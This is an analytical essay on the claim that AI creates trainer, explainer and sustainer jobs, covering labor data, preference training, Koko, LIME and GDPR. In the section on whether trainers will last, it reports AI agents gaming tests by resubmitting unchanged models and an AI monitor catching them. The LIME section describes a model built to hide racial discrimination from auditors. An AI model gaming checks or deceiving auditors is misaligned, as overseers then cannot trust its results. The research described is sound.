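# Trainers, explainers and sustainers: H. James Wilson on the new jobs AI creates

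## The 2017 article, the study behind it and the claim about jobs

Trainers, explainers and sustainers are categories of job that three consultants expected companies to create as they adopted artificial intelligence. A trainer teaches an AI system to perform a task or behave towards people. An explainer works out why a system produced a result and tells managers, customers or regulators. A sustainer checks that a system in use stays safe, fair and fit for purpose, and limits or withdraws it if it does not. The terms come from *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, an article that H. James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino published online in MIT Sloan Management Review on March 27, 2017 and revised for the magazine's summer print edition.

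All three authors worked for Accenture, a consulting and technology services company. Wilson ran its research on information technology and business, Daugherty was its chief technology and innovation officer, and Morini-Bianzino led its work on AI. In a later biography of Wilson, Accenture called the piece the magazine's most-read article of the year. The company sells AI services. According to Forrester's *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine*, it has run 12,000 generative and agentic AI projects since 2023, of which 13% have scaled. Such a firm gains if executives believe that AI creates work for people and that companies need help organizing it. The authors may still be right, but their commercial interest makes the quality of their evidence matter more.

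### The argument

Wilson and his co-authors grant that AI will displace workers. Their complaint is that the debate about displacement overlooks the jobs AI will create, which they expect to "look nothing like those that exist today." They illustrate each category with job titles, among them the empathy trainer, the algorithm forensics analyst (an explainer) and the ethics compliance manager (a sustainer). The argument has five premises:

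- AI systems need this human work. Chatbots miss sarcasm and distress until people correct them, executives distrust a "black box" (a system whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow), and somebody has to catch the unintended consequences.
- The work is unprecedented, requiring skills and training that nobody has needed before.
- The work is "uniquely human."
- Companies across industries will need it at scale.
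- The work makes what machines do "fair, transparent, and auditable."

Whether the jobs are new and how many there will be are questions about the labor market, and this section covers the evidence on both. The section on trainers covers whether AI systems need the work and whether only people can do it. One reader, Aik Koon Wee, raised that doubt under the article by asking whether AI systems would become their own trainers. The sections on explainers and sustainers cover fairness, transparency and auditability.

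A year later, in *Human + Machine*, Daugherty and Wilson (2018) placed the three roles in a larger scheme. At one end, people alone lead, empathize, create and judge, and at the other, machines alone transact, iterate, predict and adapt. Daugherty and Wilson call the space between the "missing middle" because almost no one talks about it and few companies are working to fill it. In one half of this middle, people help machines by training, explaining and sustaining them. In the other half, machines help people. They amplify a worker's insight with data, interact with people through new interfaces, and "embody," meaning that they extend a person's physical capabilities. For example, a robot arm at a BMW plant picks up a twelve-pound gear and fits it into a casing that a worker has prepared.

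### The Accenture study

The article's evidence for the three categories is an Accenture study of more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI. Accenture planned to publish the study that summer as *How Companies Are Reimagining Business Processes With IT*. In the book, the sample has grown to more than 1,500. The most likely explanation is in an April 2018 essay, *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, in which Daugherty and Wilson report that they surveyed 1,090 companies and separately examined 450 case studies, a total of 1,540. If the book's figure comes from that total, it adds survey responses to case studies, and some companies may appear in both. The book describes the sample as "practitioners" in one chapter and as "companies" in another, so its wording does not settle the question.

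The authors do not explain in either the article or the essay how Accenture chose the companies, who answered for each company, what the questions were, or how many of the firms were Accenture's clients. Fewer than a third of the companies were highly confident that their AI systems were fair and could be audited, and fewer than half were as confident that the systems were safe. Fewer than 10% had reached what the authors call the third wave of business transformation, in which people and machines continually adapt a process together. The results on confidence are fair evidence that companies had an unsolved problem in 2017, but weaker evidence that they would solve it by creating new occupations, since a worried company can also buy better software, hire an auditor or do nothing.

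Wilson later gave a more exact account of where the categories came from. In a follow-up conversation with the magazine's editor in chief, Paul Michelman, published as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, he said of the first round of research that "we didn't initially see these three job categories." They surfaced in follow-up case studies, when managers told the researchers that they were writing new job descriptions and the same titles kept recurring. (The magazine's page has no date, but Wilson mentions jobs that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation was creating "this year," which points to 2018, when the regulation took effect.)

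Case studies are a sensible way to discover a category. Managers' accounts can show that some firms were inventing such posts, but not how many firms were doing so or how many people they hired, and a job description doesn't show that anyone has filled the job. The size of the survey, which the authors mention at the start of both the article and the book chapter, therefore adds very little to the case for the three roles.

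### The claim since 2017

Daugherty and Wilson have kept the three categories in every later version. In the 2018 book they call the jobs "entirely novel positions." Murray (2018), writing about the book for TIME, reported their prediction that most new jobs would be in training, explaining and sustaining algorithms, and would not be strictly technical. *Human + Machine, Updated and Expanded* (Daugherty and Wilson, 2024), the second edition, has a new chapter on generative AI, but in its description the publisher still promises "six entirely new types" of role and cites research with 1,500 organizations, the same figure as on the 2018 jacket.

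By April 2025 Wilson was Accenture's global managing director of thought leadership and technology. *Human Plus AI* (Marr, 2025), an account of an interview with him, lists the same six roles but describes them differently. It calls trainers, explainers and sustainers "technical positions," whereas Murray had understood the new jobs to be mostly non-technical. It presents amplifying, interacting and embodying as ways in which AI transforms existing jobs. On that description, half of the "six entirely new types" are not new jobs, and the claim to novelty rests on the three roles from the original article. Eight years after that article announced the jobs' emergence, Wilson told Marr that most companies "are really still missing the job designs" that would connect people and machines.

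### Novelty

New job titles have appeared. Daugherty said in the interview that he and Wilson had found postings for an "Algorithm Explainability Engineer" and a "Financial Services Explainability Specialist," and the book's chapter on the three roles opens with Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who helped to design self-driving cars at Nissan. But economic change ordinarily produces new titles. The economist David Autor and his co-authors, who study what they call "new work," compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles and estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. It was therefore safe to predict that AI would add to the index. Wilson and his co-authors made a much stronger claim when they wrote that the skills and training had no precedents.

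The clearest counterexample comes from banks, which long before 2017 employed model validators to test the statistical models they use to price loans or estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to have models checked by people who were independent of the developers and had the authority to challenge them. These validators were to check a model's assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep checking while the model was in use. This work includes most of what Wilson and his co-authors ask of a sustainer, and much of what they ask of an explainer.

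Safety engineers are another precedent. They reconstruct accidents in aircraft and chemical plants to find the cause and prevent a repetition, just as the article's algorithm forensics analyst conducts an "autopsy" on a bad decision. The article's ethics compliance manager would step in if a credit-approval system discriminated against applicants from certain areas. Compliance officers at lenders were already looking for that pattern in the decisions of human loan officers.

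Some of Daugherty and Wilson's descriptions also support this. They compare the "machine relations manager," who reviews the performance of AI systems and promotes or demotes them, to a human resources manager. They advise companies to choose their first trainers from expert employees who already work with the systems. In the interview, Wilson counted data scientists and machine learning engineers as trainers, along with the line managers with robotics experience whom Tesla was recruiting. Daugherty counted the technician who rearranges robots on a factory floor as a sustainer. Categories this wide include many occupations that were well established by 2017.

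The claim that these jobs are new is strongest for the trainers who shape how a system talks. Microsoft had a poet, a novelist and a playwright working on the personality of Cortana, its digital assistant, and it is hard to name an earlier trade in which writers gave a product its own way of talking to millions of customers. Even so, the work drew on existing skills. Robyn Ewing, who worked on the personality of a health-care program called Sophie, had previously developed television scripts for Hollywood studios.

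Explaining and sustaining look more like established professions extended to a new kind of machine. Michelman suggested that nobody had ever trained to do these jobs, and Daugherty answered with apprenticeships and company learning platforms. If the work has precedents, a company can also recruit people from model validation, safety engineering and compliance, who would bring tested methods.

### Scale

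The article contains no estimate of how many people would do these jobs. Joseph Psotka, a reader, objected to this in the comments. He expected 7 million jobs in transport, 14 million in retail and 10 million in services to disappear within 15 years, and guessed that the three new categories "might have a million jobs combined." His numbers were unsupported, but his objection was sound, because the article answers only whether AI creates jobs, which is an easier question than whether it creates enough of them to matter to displaced workers.

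Michelman asked directly about the number of new jobs. Daugherty replied that they "certainly are a drop in the bucket," but argued that this was the wrong comparison. According to Accenture's research, about 10% of work is human-only and about 35% is open to automation. The remaining 55% or so is "augmentable," meaning that people will still do it, but differently and with machines. Wilson gave the example of a bioscience company where robotic equipment allowed scientists to complete about 400 times as many experiments each week, and he acknowledged that the original article had hardly discussed such changes. The percentages describe the content of work, not numbers of jobs, and Daugherty did not explain how Accenture arrived at them. His answer still narrows the article's claim about new jobs considerably, because it places most of AI's effect in existing jobs.

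The interview also includes figures for two of the roles, both of which depend on a generous definition of the role. Wilson said that "by some estimates" the European data protection law was creating about 75,000 explainer jobs in a single year, but he did not name the source. Daugherty counted as sustainers the "tens of thousands" of people whom Facebook had added to manage its algorithms after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users.

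By 2026 there was much more to measure, but still no count of the three categories. One obstacle is that conventional statistics can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* explains. The closest thing to a count is *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The center's researchers built a classifier to pick out job postings for people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people held such jobs. They put the number at about 519,000 in the United States in March 2026, roughly a third of one percent of everyone employed. Demand has risen steeply, and of about 1.6 million postings since 2010, more than 331,000 date from 2025.

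Most of these people are trainers in the broad sense that Wilson used in the interview. The definition requires specialized knowledge and a direct contribution to technical development, so it leaves out most explainers and sustainers, and probably most of the workers who label data for modest pay. It also includes engineers whose occupation predates the article. Half a million is therefore too low a count for all three categories and too high a count of new trainer jobs.

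Larger figures in circulation measure other things. LinkedIn counted 639,000 AI-related job postings in the United States between 2023 and 2025, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. A news report that Human Progress quotes gave nearly the same number, 640,000, as jobs that AI had "created," although a posting does not always lead to a hire. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) puts the new roles at 1.3 million worldwide, including AI engineers, data annotators and the "forward-deployed" engineers whom technology firms send to work alongside their customers. It lists more than 600,000 data-center jobs separately. The Economist, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, estimated in September 2026 that AI had created around 1 million jobs in America, against roughly 200,000 lay-offs attributed to it since mid-2023.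 Many of those jobs come from building AI infrastructure, and work such as wiring a data center does not fit the categories of trainer, explainer or sustainer.

Lay-offs may also be the wrong thing to compare with the new jobs. *1m+ missing jobs*, by the Axios reporters Irwin and Brown (2026), describes a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The study compared white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019 and found it 1.5 million jobs short, at about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from employers not hiring people rather than from lay-offs. In industries with widespread AI use, the share of postings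 for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, so nobody can attribute the whole 1.5 million to AI. The entire AI development workforce in the CSET count, half a million people, is about a third the size of the shortfall. Many of them presumably hold white-collar jobs, in which case the total of 31.9 million already includes them and the shortfall is what remains after their hiring. Psotka was about right on the order of magnitude of the new jobs but has so far been wrong about the losses, which have appeared in offices and not in the transport, retail and service work he feared for.

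Daugherty's point that changed jobs would far outnumber new ones has held up better than the article's emphasis on new categories. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that more than 70% of American workers could need some degree of reinvention, because new tasks may take up more than 15% of their time. They expect about 11 million people (range 6 million to 16 million) to have to change occupation over the coming decade. These estimates come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how fast companies automate. Even the low estimate of 6 million is more than eleven times the number of AI development workers that CSET found.

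## Trainers: people who teach AI systems how to behave

Trainers' work ranges from simple tasks, such as helping translation programs and other language software make fewer errors, to complex ones, such as teaching a system to behave like a person. In an early example from MIT Sloan Management Review, Yahoo engineers had built an algorithm that detected sarcasm with at least 80% accuracy. That figure means little by itself, because if one post in five is sarcastic, an algorithm that never detects sarcasm is also right 80% of the time.

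Daugherty and Wilson name five kinds of trainer in the 2018 book:

- An **empathy trainer** teaches a system to respond with compassion, for instance to a customer whose luggage has gone missing.
- A **personality trainer** gives a system a consistent manner that suits the company's brand, as the writers behind Cortana did.
- A **worldview and localization trainer** prepares a system for cultural differences, such as the warmer attitude to robots that the book finds in Japan.
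- An **interaction modeler** uses expert employees as models for a machine's behavior. Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, develops robots that shadow people at work and learn, for example, when to interrupt one job for a more urgent one.
- A **data hygienist** removes noise and hidden bias from data before a system learns from it.

Some of the book's evidence for these jobs is weak. It mentions that the robot maker Fanuc has trained 47,000 people to use its equipment, but those people were learning to use robots, not teaching them. To show the need for data hygienists, it cites an experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which a system supposedly became aggressive after learning a hunting game and cooperative after learning to gather fruit. DeepMind's paper reported nearly the opposite. Its agents attacked each other over scarce fruit and learned to hunt together. In both games the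 rewards produced the behavior, so there was no faulty data for a data hygienist to clean.

Wilson widened the category further by including data scientists and machine learning engineers, so that it covered nearly everyone who builds an AI system. In the same interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, he added colleagues from marketing or operations who identify problems for the engineers to solve. A diagram in the book includes a crowd that trains a system "passively," and by that standard any customer whose clicks a company records would be a trainer. Trainers are also hard to distinguish from sustainers, since one of Wilson's examples of a sustainer is the "AI safety trainer" in a self-driving car. The definition excludes few people other than those who use or check a system without changing it. It is more useful to define a trainer more narrowly, as someone who supplies the examples,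 corrections and standards from which a system learns.

### Koko and the empathy trainer

The main example in both the article and the book is Koko, a New York startup that grew out of the MIT Media Lab. Its software helped digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa respond to people in distress. When Koko gave an unsuitable reply, a human trainer corrected it, and the algorithm used the correction to choose better replies later. In the one result the book reproduces, Alexa alone answered an anxious user with a stock phrase, but with Koko it told a user who feared failing an exam that a little anxiety sharpens the mind. The book does not report how often the system responded this well.

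Koko later became a service on which people with mental health problems support one another. In October 2022 it ran a trial with GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, users could have the model draft a reply to someone's message, then edit, send or reject it. The trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris said people rated the assisted messages significantly higher than messages humans wrote alone, and response times fell by half. Koko still ended the trial after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile."

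The trial drew public criticism in January 2023, when Morris described it on Twitter. He wrote that the approach stopped working when "people" learned that a machine had helped write the messages, and many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable users. Morris replied that "people" meant his own team, and that a notice on each assisted message named the bot. Koko had not submitted the trial to an ethics board and was not legally required to. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the trial "highly unethical" if users had not given clear consent, and said that an independent committee should have reviewed it.

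The trial also shows how much the empathy trainer's job had changed in five years. In 2017, Koko's own trainers taught its system what to say. In 2022, Koko used a model that another company had trained, and the person at the keyboard approved or rejected each draft. The disagreement between the ratings and Morris's judgment also matters, because developers use ratings to train language models, and a trainer who followed the ratings here would have kept the bot running.

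### Training from human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful. Developers then use human judgments to shape its behavior, in a sequence that OpenAI made widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Trainers write example answers to a range of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
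2. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and trainers rank them. Ranking takes less time than writing.
3. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to the rankings. It assigns each answer a number, r, which should be higher for answers that trainers would prefer.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the earlier model discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

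The third step usually relies on this formula for two answers, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, which is 1 here, and predicts that trainers will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the trainers' actual choices as closely as possible.

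A ranked pair is the modern equivalent of one correction at Koko. The reward model extends the trainer's judgment to millions of answers that no person will read, so each trainer has much more influence and any bias the trainers share matters more. If they tend to prefer flattery, the model learns to flatter. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat model, a figure cited in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

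Rankings have another weakness, which explains much of the current demand for expert trainers. Josh Dzieza reported in The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026 that chatbots trained on ratings were good at sounding clever but often too unreliable for practical work (a Chinese version appeared as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, which other people and machines often use to judge the chatbots' answers.

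### Written rules for personality

Much of the personality trainer's work has also moved into written standards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior." An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful," a description that an empathy trainer of 2017 could have worked from.

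OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds guidance on reading context and following relevant social norms. The added guidance overlaps with the work of the worldview and localization trainer. OpenAI says it made the change because models need judgment in situations their instructions do not address, so its trainers now have to teach general values instead of detailed style rules.

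Daugherty and Wilson expected that the chatbot would become the face of the brand and that companies would need people to shape it. Under OpenAI's arrangement, OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the model. Other companies direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. A retailer that wants a cheerful assistant can write instructions for a model whose character OpenAI has largely settled. This leaves far fewer jobs for personality trainers than if each brand employed its own. It also helps accountability, because anyone can read the Spec and compare it with what a model does, whereas Cortana's writers worked out of public view. But the Spec describes only what OpenAI intends, and a model may behave differently.

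### The Dublin experiment

In *Creating the symbiotic AI workforce of the future* (MIT Sloan Management Review, October 2019), Wilson and Daugherty describe testing a different kind of trainer in an experiment at Accenture's innovation hub in Dublin. The participants were nine registered nurses who worked as medical coders, translating the diagnoses and treatments in patients' charts into the codes that hospitals send to insurers. Their employer had recently introduced an AI system that scanned the charts for drug treatments and linked them to medical conditions.

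Before the experiment, a data scientist looked for patterns in the coders' manual entries and updated the system's database of links. Accenture's team built an interface that let the nurses correct and validate the links themselves, using their medical knowledge and some basic statistics. They needed no technical retraining. Afterward, eight of the nine felt more positive about working with AI every day, and two-thirds felt positive about future job opportunities.

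These results are very imprecise because they come from only nine people. Even if the nurses had been a random sample of medical coders, eight out of nine would be compatible with a true share of about 52% to almost 100%, and six out of nine with 30% to 93%. The article mentions no comparison group, and the nurses may have enjoyed a design team's attention as much as the new duties. Wilson and Daugherty also state that the nurses and the AI together achieved better outcomes than either could alone. This is the claim that matters most to patients and insurers, but readers cannot check it because Wilson and Daugherty publish no accuracy figures.

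The experiment does show that such an arrangement is feasible. The nurses at first blamed human colleagues for the AI's errors, but learned to recognize the real source as they worked with it. This suggests that correcting a system can teach people where it fails, which is useful for human oversight. But the experiment counts against the original claim about job creation, because no one was hired as a trainer. Nurses took over a task from a data scientist and kept their existing jobs.

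### Trainers for hire

Wilson and Daugherty acknowledged in the same article that many large companies were outsourcing the trainer's role, an option the book had recommended. One of the book's examples is Init.ai, which asked its own employees to stage conversations as training data. When this did not scale, it hired the crowdsourcing firm Mighty AI to supply people who would role-play customers and staff.

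By 2026, outsourcing had become a large business. Mercor, founded by three 19-year-olds in 2023, sells training data to AI developers and reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025. It pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45 an hour. Its competitors include Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as labor middlemen between professionals and the AI laboratories.

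At the top end, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The tasks closely follow the training sequence. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan quotes a recruiting email he received for work writing prompts and reference answers and grading a model's output.

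Dzieza's report describes one worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI when she saw an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* reproduces this passage. An AI program interviewed her. To start, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, and no one told her whose model they were training. Mercor paused the project after two days and canceled it a few days later.

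Her next offer came with 45 minutes' notice of an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening. The task was to judge a chatbot's conversations and whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. This combines the work of the empathy and localization trainers, and is perhaps the closest match in practice to the book's job descriptions. The terms of employment are very different from those of the salaried writers at Microsoft. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes another passage of the report, in which a worker waiting for tasks wants to know "whether I can sleep or not."

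Many of these trainers are teaching models the work of their own professions. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal that she jokes about "training AI to take my job someday," Futurism reported.

Wilson raised part of this problem in May 2018, when he told a class at MIT that algorithms depend on a great deal of human labor and asked how companies could give these workers more sophisticated tasks, "so it's not a hidden form of global labor" (Eastwood, *How artificial intelligence is reimagining work*). His worry was justified. In January 2023 TIME reported that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Wilson's remedy was more sophisticated work, which lawyers and scientists now do for higher pay, but even this work is still hidden and insecure.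 That also limits what trainers can contribute to oversight, because people who do not know which product they are training cannot object to its use or warn those it will affect.

### Whether the role will last

In *Will your kids be ready for these jobs*, a 2018 piece about the book, the columnist Justin Fox wrote that some of its jobs felt "kind of transitional," because AI systems would presumably become so good that they no longer needed training in empathy or personality. Daugherty told him that companies would need such roles "for a very long time to come." Fox also offered evidence for Daugherty's view, noting that combined employment in accounting, law, computer services and technical consulting had grown from 2.3 million to 5.6 million since 1990, even though computers had taken over clerical work.

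Mercor's 30,000 contractors are evidence for Daugherty's view so far. But AI has already taken over some of the tasks. In training from AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a person, usually following principles that people have written. Anthropic described a version of this, called "constitutional AI," in 2022. The Allen Institute for AI used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge answers for Tülu 3, an open model that learned from roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Fox was therefore right about the simplest part of the job, choosing the better of two replies.

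Chen and colleagues tested whether AI can also take over the more skilled work of designing the training. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, models trained with the best methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

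For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On all seven failures they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Starting from a human idea did not improve the results.

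In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This was far less data than the 1.4 million comparisons used for Llama 2-Chat. If the result holds for behavior beyond the ten failures, developers will need far fewer people to rank answers.

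People still chose the failures and the tests, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems that a test can measure. It is harder to measure whether a reply is kind or a legal argument is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in such cases automated research may produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues' agents also had an incentive to exploit the tests. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, for example by resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, and another AI system monitoring them caught this.

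Demand for trainers is therefore likely to last longest where nobody has yet written down what good work is. Once an expert writes down the criteria, a model can apply them to any number of answers without that expert. Fox's and Daugherty's claims are compatible, because the category can survive for decades while particular jobs within it last for months, or two days in Katya's case. Very few trainers decide what a system ought to do, which is the hardest part of the work to hand over to a model because a company that let a model draft its behavior rules would still be responsible for them.

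## Explainers: people who say why a system gave its answer

In the 2018 book, Daugherty and Wilson divide the explainer's role into three jobs:

- An **algorithm forensics analyst** performs the "autopsy" after a failure.
- A **transparency analyst** records why each of a company's systems is opaque. A vendor may be keeping the code secret, for example, or the model may be too complex to follow.
- An **explainability strategist** decides what kind of system to use for a task, weighing accuracy against how easily people can explain the results, and may reject AI altogether.

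In the interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Wilson described explainers in banks, who answer customers' questions about automated decisions, and in health care, who tell physicians why a system makes a recommendation. Daugherty added the example of self-driving cars, where an explainer has to understand road conditions as well as the software.

The word "explain" covers three tasks here. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score. An explanation of the mechanism describes how the model turns any application into a score. An explanation of the decision identifies what in this application lowered the score. A justification gives good reasons for refusing the loan. It requires evidence that the model predicts repayment and that its criteria are lawful and fair, which the bank may lack even when it can explain the decision.

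### How LIME works

Gopi Gopalakrishnan, a reader who commented on the interview at MIT Sloan Management Review, asked how an explainer could do the job when even a model's developers cannot fully understand its decisions. The 2017 article had recommended LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which avoids the problem because it never looks inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. They reasoned that a complex model may behave simply in the neighborhood of a single case, even if no simple description fits the whole of it. LIME has five steps:

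1. Describe the case with features that people understand, such as the words in a document or the qualifications in a job application.
2. Create variants of the case by removing features at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight, larger for those closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The coefficients of this simple model are the explanation.

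In mathematical form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the original model, z is a variant, and π(z) is the variant's weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ controls how fast the weight falls. L is the simple model's total error, giving more weight to variants near the original. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting the number of features.

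The article's example is a recruiting system that picks a candidate for a research job. Education and deep expertise in a narrow field count in the candidate's favor, and inexperience working in teams counts against them. Suppose the system scores the candidate 80 out of 100. The scores in this table are invented, D is the number of changes to the application, and σ² is 2.

| Change to the application | Score (invented) | Weight |
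|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1.00 |
| Remove degree | 70 | 0.61 |
| Remove expertise | 50 | 0.61 |
| Add team experience | 85 | 0.61 |
| Remove degree and expertise | 45 | 0.14 |
| Remove degree, add team experience | 75 | 0.14 |
| Remove expertise, add team experience | 55 | 0.14 |
| Make all three changes | 50 | 0.01 |

The best-fitting sum adds about 29 points for the expertise and 9 for the degree, and subtracts 5 for the lack of team experience. It is not exact, since it predicts about 42 points for a candidate without the degree or the expertise, and the system gave 45.

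The analyst now knows which features move this candidate's score and by roughly how much. That is useful, but the article overstated what LIME does when it described it as explaining a prediction's "underlying rationale and trustworthiness." The coefficients don't show why the system gives weight to expertise, whether experts make better researchers, or whether the choice was fair. If the system learned from recruiters who favored a few universities that admitted few women, LIME would show only that education raised the score.

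LIME is most useful when a person can easily recognize a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages they had held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting," "Host" and "Re," which the accuracy figure alone would have hidden. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism, so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to this dataset and would have failed elsewhere.

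### Objections to LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, the features may be unable to express the real reason. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of image patches will reveal that. Second, if the model behaves erratically even on inputs close to the case being explained, no simple sum will describe it faithfully, although the analyst can measure how badly the sum fits.

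They also considered LIME "fairly robust" to the randomness of its sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this, tracing uncertainty in the explanations to several sources, including the random choice of variants and the definition of closeness. The recruiting example is small enough to include every variant, so its result doesn't depend on chance, but it still depends on the definition of closeness. If all eight rows counted equally, the degree would be worth 7.5 points instead of 9. In a model with hundreds of features, such choices can change which features appear in the explanation. An analyst who reports the result of one run as the cause of a decision overstates what the method can show.

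A dishonest company could also deceive the analyst, as Dylan Slack and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Sameer Singh, showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME's variants often look unlike any real case, so a second model can learn to detect them. Slack's team built a system that discriminated by race when it scored real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected a variant. LIME's explanations then described the harmless rule. This is a serious weakness for auditors, because companies have more reason to exploit it the more they have to hide.

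Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence that companies should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly. She reasoned that an explanation that sometimes disagrees with the black box is sometimes wrong, while one that always agreed would make the black box unnecessary. She also denied that readable models must be less accurate. Her example uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used. Using age and sex in this way may well be unfair, but a defendant can see the rules and challenge them.

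In their book, Daugherty and Wilson partly agree with Rudin. They suggest deep learning for an internal task such as scheduling deliveries, but "falling rule lists" for health-care or consumer applications that regulators will examine closely. A falling rule list, which Rudin helped to invent, is a series of if-then rules in descending order of risk. Her argument is strongest for data that fits in a table, such as a credit file or a job application, which covers most of the decisions the article discusses. A short list of rules can't do what a language model does. For credit and hiring, the explainability strategist is the most valuable of the three explainers, because a good choice of model at the start leaves the forensics analyst little to reconstruct.

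### The right to explanation

The article predicted that some of the demand for explainers would come from the law. It said the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which consumers could use to fight any purely algorithmic decision that affected them.

The binding text is less clear. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such decisions are allowed, the person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved." The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is in the preamble. A recital guides interpretation but creates no right by itself.

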